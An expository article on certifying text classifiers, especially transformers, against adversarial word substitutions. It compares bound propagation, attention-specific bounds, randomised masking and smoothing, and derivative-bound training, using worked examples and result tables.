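The simplest way to prove that a classifier is robust on an input is to classify every permitted version of that input. A review with ten replaceable words and five options for each has $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ versions, which take just under three hours to check at 1,000 texts per second. With twenty such words, there are about 95 trillion versions, and checking them takes about 3,000 years.

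Practical methods calculate an upper bound on how much any permitted edit could change the classifier's output. This bound can overestimate the change, so a text may be robust even when the method cannot prove it. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and the method proves robust. It can be low because the classifier is not robust or because the bound is too loose.

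### Bounds that pass through the layers

Bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. For example, the first number in the embedding of "Nice" becomes a range that covers the first number in the embedding of every permitted substitute. Each operation then turns the ranges of its inputs into a range for its output. If the final range for $F$, the log odds of a positive review, is entirely above zero, no permitted edit can make the label negative.

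The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lower and upper bound for each value and ignores how the values depend on each other. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x-x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. Attention computes queries, keys and values from the same vectors, so this error occurs throughout a transformer.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first method for transformers. They bound each number by linear functions of the changed embeddings, which lets terms like $x-x$ cancel. But attention also multiplies uncertain quantities: queries by keys, then attention weights by values. A product isn't linear, so they enclose it between two linear functions. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, then

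$$l_y x+l_x y-l_xl_y\;\le\;xy\;\le\;u_y x+l_x y-l_xu_y$$

Suppose one number in a query is 2 and can vary from 1 to 3, and the matching number in a key is 3 and can vary from 2 to 4. Their product for the original text is 6, but the formulas bound it between 5 and 7. The next layer multiplies these wider ranges again.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on small transformers with one to three layers, which they trained from scratch. For ten test sentences from each dataset, they computed how far one word's embedding could move in any direction with a guarantee that the label would stay the same. They also tried every word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that flipped the label. The average distances were:

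| Dataset and layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yelp, 1 layer** | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| **Yelp, 2 layers** | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| **Yelp, 3 layers** | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| **SST, 1 layer** | 0.0003 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| **SST, 2 layers** | 0.0000004 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| **SST, 3 layers** | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

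On Yelp, the distance certified with linear bounds shrank almost sevenfold from one layer to three, while the distance to the nearest harmful word stayed about the same. The bounds probably became looser while the classifier's robustness changed little. The table doesn't prove this, because a harmful shift that matches no real word could lie closer than the nearest harmful word.

Mixing positions also makes the calculation slow, since every output depends on every input position. Shi and colleagues sped it up by expressing the attention bounds in terms of only the edited words. On a smaller Yelp model, this cut the time from 140 to 26 seconds and left the certified distance almost unchanged.

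They did not attempt BERT because they considered it too hard to verify tightly. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, but the ranges became too wide to certify anything.

### Why the bounds are loose

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows that a single attention head is surprisingly easy to certify against a list of word substitutions. Let $s_j$ be the attention score of word $j$, and let $h_j$ be its value measured along the direction of interest. The head's output exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

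$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}>\lambda\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)>0$$

If the query is fixed, each term on the right depends on only one word, so choosing the worst option for each word separately gives the worst combination. If the word that supplies the query can also change, the calculation runs once for each of its options. For ten words with five options each, this means computing a few hundred attention scores instead of checking 9.8 million texts.

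The shortcut stops working after the first layer of an encoder. Every token's vector then depends on all ten words, so the terms in the second layer no longer vary independently.

Bound propagation handles later layers, but its bounds are loose because it bounds each operation separately and adds up the worst cases. Suppose an attacker can choose two numbers $a$ and $b$ with $a^2+b^2\le1$. Separate bounds allow $a^2$ and $b^2$ to reach 1 each, which gives a limit of 2 for a sum that never exceeds 1. The excess grows with more numbers. Ataei calculates that separate bounds overstate the second-order part of the change in layer normalisation's variance by a factor of 767 when the variance is computed from 768 numbers. Shi and colleagues had removed the variance from their models' normalisation to get tighter bounds.

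Ataei predicts that the second-order part of the change is overstated by a median factor of 140 in parts of GPT-2 that span a whole layer and a head in the next. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) offers tighter bounds for the softmax but leaves those for the products to future work.

### What a causal mask would remove

A causal mask would simplify part of this calculation. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the attacker may change only the 50th. In an encoder, all 100 vectors are uncertain after the first layer, so each later layer has 10,000 query–key pairs in which both the query and the key are uncertain. In a decoder, the first 49 vectors keep their exact values in every layer, so only 1,326 of the permitted pairs have both an uncertain query and an uncertain key. The decoder would have 5,050 such pairs if the attacker could change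 only the first token, and one if the attacker could change only the last.

Having fewer uncertain products doesn't guarantee a tighter bound on the label, because the readout may still attend mostly to the edited words. The encoder also has an advantage in the first layer because its readout query is fixed, while an attacker may be able to edit a decoder's last token.

Ataei's measurements suggest that a fixed query makes the bounds much tighter. When each token's vector could shift by 0.5% of its length, linear bounds on a typical GPT-2 head exceeded the worst case by 5% of the output's range with a fixed query, and by 64% when the query could also vary. So the encoder could have an advantage in the first layer and the decoder in later ones. This is inferred from the structure of the calculation rather than measured, because Shi and colleagues tested only models without a mask, and the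 only trained model Ataei tested was GPT-2, which has a mask.

### Voting on masked copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without tracking any numbers through the network. It makes many random copies of a text, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. *Text-CRS* (2023) notes that this works with any classifier and scales to large models. In the notation of *CluCERT* (2025), which applies the idea to large language models, the smoothed classifier is

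$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\bigl[f(T(x))=c\bigr]$$

where $T(x)$ is a random copy of $x$ and $f$ is the original classifier.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, make the copies by hiding random words. Suppose a review has 40 words, and each copy keeps four of them and hides the rest. If an attacker replaces five words and a copy happens to keep none of those five, it is identical to the copy of the original review with the same words hidden. Its vote therefore can't change. For a text of $n$ words with $k$ kept and $d$ replaced, the share of copies that keep no replaced word is

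$$\binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom nk$$

In this example the share is 57.3%, so the attacker can influence at most 42.7% of the votes. If the correct label gets more than 92.7% of the votes on the original review, it will still have more than 50% after any five replacements.

Most texts have far too many possible masks to try them all, so the true vote share has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose that 960 of 1,000 random copies of the review vote "positive". A standard statistical calculation then gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 93.7%. Subtracting the votes that an attacker could influence leaves:

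| Words replaced | Copies that keep none of them | Guaranteed share for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 90% | 84% |
| **3** | 72% | 66% |
| **5** | 57% | 51% |
| **6** | 51% | 44% |

The review is certified against any five replacements, but not against six. The 99.9% refers to the sampling, which has at most a 0.1% chance of drawing copies so favourable that the calculation overestimates the true share. The 0.1% is not an attacker's success rate.

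The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the original classifier, so the developer has to run the classifier many times for each text. The argument doesn't depend on the attention mask, so an encoder and a decoder with the same vote share on the same text would get the same certificate.

### What masking costs in accuracy

Zeng and colleagues object that earlier certificates assume the defender knows how the attacker will choose synonyms. Their own certificates cover any replacement word, including misspellings, so the defender needs no synonym list. The certificates hold for more than half of the texts in AG News against any change of five words, and for more than half of those in SST-2 against any change of two.

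Such a broad guarantee is not always desirable. "Any change" includes replacing "Nice" with "Awful", and a person would want the label to change too. This matters little for most news items, but two words may determine whether a short review is positive or negative, and a classifier that keeps the same label however those words change will miss some changes of opinion.

Masking seems well suited to encoders, because they are pretrained to predict hidden words from the remaining ones. *RobustMask* (2025) gives this as a reason for using the same defence in models that rank search results. A decoder pretrained to predict the next word has not learned to handle masked text, although fine-tuning could teach it to. The match is imperfect even for encoders, since pretraining typically hides 15 to 40% of the tokens and smoothing can hide more than 90%.

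Heavy masking can leave too little text to classify accurately. *CERT-ED* (2024) tested Zeng and colleagues' method at different masking rates and found only small losses of accuracy on unedited text for AG News and two other datasets, but on IMDb, masking 95% of the words reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. *CERT-ED* proposes deleting words instead, which gave higher accuracy on unedited text and stronger certificates on four of five datasets. On AG News, whose texts average 38 words, masking did better than deletion when more than 90% of the words were removed. Masking preserves the positions of the remaining words, which helps when few are left.

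### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

*SAFER* (2020) makes random copies of an input by swapping words for synonyms, and claims to be the first method to give BERT a practically useful certified accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report that *SAFER*'s ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82% in exchange for some robustness. They attribute the loss to *SAFER* linking synonyms of synonyms, which treats many unrelated words as interchangeable.

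Their own method, CISS, combines bound propagation with smoothing. A small convolutional network first turns the text into a vector, and interval bounds limit how far word substitutions can move that vector. The network is shallow, so the bounds stay usable. CISS then adds random noise to the vector many times, and BERT classifies the noisy versions. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correct label's true vote share is at least $p$, the label is safe as long as substitutions move the vector by no more than

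$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.99$, for instance, $R$ is about 2.33. If the interval bounds show that no permitted substitution moves the vector by more than 2, the text gets a certificate. Zhao and colleagues drew 30,000 noisy versions per text for this step and required 99.9% confidence.

They tested the methods with one shared table of substitutes and no limit on the number of words changed. They also ran ASCC as an attack, converting the synonym mixtures it found back to real words. The two kinds of accuracy were:

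| Method | Yelp: certified | Yelp: under attack | IMDb: certified | IMDb: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain BERT** | – | 50.1% | – | 5.7% |
| **Interval bounds on a convolutional network** | 83.8% | 84.5% | 68.6% | 74.8% |
| **SAFER with BERT** | 80.6% | 80.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| **CISS with BERT** | 90.6% | 91.7% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

For CISS, certified accuracy is below accuracy under attack by 1.1 percentage points on Yelp and 1.8 on IMDb. The true share of texts on which it withstands every permitted substitution lies between the two figures. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because each certified text has a proof, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound because the attack found a successful edit for each of the remaining correctly labelled texts. The two figures are identical for *SAFER*, but Zhao and colleagues may have reused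 the certified figures as the accuracy under attack.

Plain BERT has no certificate, so its true accuracy on IMDb under these rules could be anywhere from 0 to 5.7%. Most accuracies under attack in earlier experiments are also upper limits, with no proven lower limit above zero.

These narrow ranges hold only for substitutions in the table. When Zhao and colleagues combined word substitutions with paraphrasing and irrelevant sentences, CISS's accuracy on Yelp fell to 80.7%, about ten points below its certified accuracy. The certificates were still correct, but they didn't cover those edits.

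### The 2026 growth-bound method

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, bound a network's first and second derivatives. Let $M_j$ be the largest possible size of the first derivative of an output $F$ with respect to input number $j$, and $T_{jk}$ the largest possible size of the second derivative with respect to inputs $j$ and $k$. If an edit moves each input number $j$ by $\delta_j$, then

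$$|F(x')-F(x)|\;\le\;\sum_jM_j|\delta_j|+\frac12\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

Training penalises large values of both $M$ and $T$. The penalty on $T$ limits how much harm combined edits can do beyond the sum of their separate first-order effects.

Bouri and colleagues derive these bounds for LSTMs and convolutional networks and test them on a BiLSTM and a CNN. Their method does not cover BERT or any other transformer. Extending it would require bounds on the derivatives of attention, which exist only when the inputs are bounded.

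Bouri and colleagues use the term "certified accuracy" for accuracy under three attacks, which is not certified accuracy in the sense used here. They ran the attacks on 1,000 texts per dataset that the model had already labelled correctly. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, their CNN kept 90.7% of its correct labels under the PSO attack, compared with 67.3% for an earlier version that bounds only first derivatives. But the new CNN was less accurate on unedited text, at 63.3% compared with 72.8%. By the paper's definitions, accuracy under attack over all test texts would therefore be about 57% for the new method and 49% for the old one, a lead of about 8 points instead of 23.
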